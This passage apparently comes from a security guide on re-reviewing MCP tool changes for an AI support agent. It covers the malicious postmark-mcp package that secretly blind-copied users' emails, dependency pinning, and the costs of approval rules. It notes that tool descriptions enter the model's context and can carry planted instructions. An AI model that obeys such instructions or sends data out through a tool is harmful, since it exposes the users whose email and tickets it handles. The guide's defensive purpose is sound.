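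The new tool therefore undoes a limit on `send_email`, even though nobody has changed `send_email` itself. The reviewer could reject `update_ticket` or restrict it to changing the ticket's status. If the company accepts it, the team has to test it together with each of the four existing tools. The company should also check the connector's credential. A read-only credential would block the update even if the gateway failed, but an administrator's key would not.

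ChatGPT workspaces handle custom MCP servers similarly. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT keeps a frozen copy of the approved tools and their inputs. When an administrator refreshes the list, new actions stay off by default and ChatGPT shows changes to existing ones side by side. But ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators that an app needs review, so someone has to schedule the refresh.

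For some apps, administrators can also set a policy that enables all new actions, only those that read, or none. The read-only option would block `update_ticket` but allow a new tool that exports every ticket.

### Changed code behind an unchanged description

According to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, OpenAI locks a public app's tool list when the developer submits it, but calls still go to the developer's live server. The developer can change that server's behavior at any time.

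The best-documented case of a tool turning malicious after people had adopted it is `postmark-mcp`, a package for sending email that its developer published on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. The security company Koi reported in September 2025 that fifteen versions worked properly before version 1.0.16 began sending blind copies of users' emails to an outside address. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, also identifies 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. The email service Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package, which impersonated it.

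Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates every release from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18 between September 15 and 17, so the fifteen good versions span at most three days. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. None of these accounts identifies a company whose security team had formally approved the package.

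The fingerprint above would not have detected the change. Snyk found that the only notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 was in the code that builds the outgoing message. The tool's name and arguments did not show the blind copy. A manifest would also have matched, because the blind copies went out through the same email service. The support company's email rule would have compared the visible recipient with the ticket and allowed the message.

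Checking the software's reported version number wouldn't have helped either, because release 1.0.18 contained a file listing its version as 1.0.14, and the server reported version 1.0.0 to clients. The email service's log could have revealed the attack, since it can show blind-copy recipients.

The company can detect changed code on its own machines by hashing the installed package and all its dependencies. Fixing the package's version number isn't enough, because its dependencies can still change. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a server that the security company Corelight had set to one exact release. The server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks because the launcher downloaded them again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed, including the one that handles cryptography.

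*Scanning the Harness* (2026) found that 24.5% of coding-agent setups with MCP configuration named at least one package without specifying a version.

Corelight solved the problem for five servers by installing each one once from a list of exact packages and their hashes, then starting that copy directly. Over two weeks and 457 starts, none of the installed package lists changed.

If a provider runs the server, the company can't hash the server's code. In tests by Ameur and colleagues, a change in behaviour that left the schema identical got past every approval rule, including the one triggered by any change to a definition. For such a server, the company has to rely on limits in its own systems and repeat its tests on a schedule.

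### What strict re-review costs

Ameur and colleagues counted how often each rule would have asked for new approval of an existing tool, over releases spanning 21 months:

| Rule | Requests for approval |
|---|---|
| Ask after any change to the definition | 2,004 |
| Ask after any change to the input schema | 1,197 |
| Ask only if the schema may allow something new | 645 |
| Ask only if old calls may stop working | 617 |

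The last rule is a poor choice because it saves only 28 requests compared with the one above it and silently accepts all the compatible changes that widen a tool. Ameur and colleagues propose the third rule, but they warn that even 645 requests could lead people to approve without reading.

The rule also ignores changes to descriptions, which accounted for most of the difference between 1,197 and 2,004 requests. Ignoring them is risky for the support agent because a tool's description enters the model's context and can contain instructions. The company can reduce the work by reviewing each update as a whole. The 2,004 requests came from at most 565 updates, so a reviewer would have seen about three or four changes at a time.

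Delaying updates also creates security risks. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have downloaded that day, and some of those packages were important for security. A company that takes a month to review updates may spend that month running software with a known flaw. James Lagermann of Corelight told Zorz that he checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning if he finds one.

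Reviews by an outside platform can take longer. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread waited about two weeks for approval of an update. Even a small edit needs review. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez asked why one changed description hadn't appeared in ChatGPT and was told that it needed a new version and another review.

Employees who can't get their work done may also turn to agents that nobody has approved. OpenAI gives no figures for this risk, but it is plausible enough to justify matching the review to the change:

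| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Reworded description | A reviewer compares the texts. The agent keeps using the old one meanwhile. |
| New argument or wider range of values | Hold the tool and repeat its tests |
| New tool | Hold it and test it with every other tool |
| New code behind the same definition | Rerun the automated tests, with security fixes first in the queue |
| New model or harness | Return to stage 2 and repeat the tests with malicious tickets |
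| Approval reaches its expiry date | Repeat the full review |

The company should set a deadline for each kind of review, such as one working day for a reworded description. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the request should go to a deputy while the new version stays blocked. Employees waiting for the tool should be able to see which check it still has to pass and what evidence is needed.
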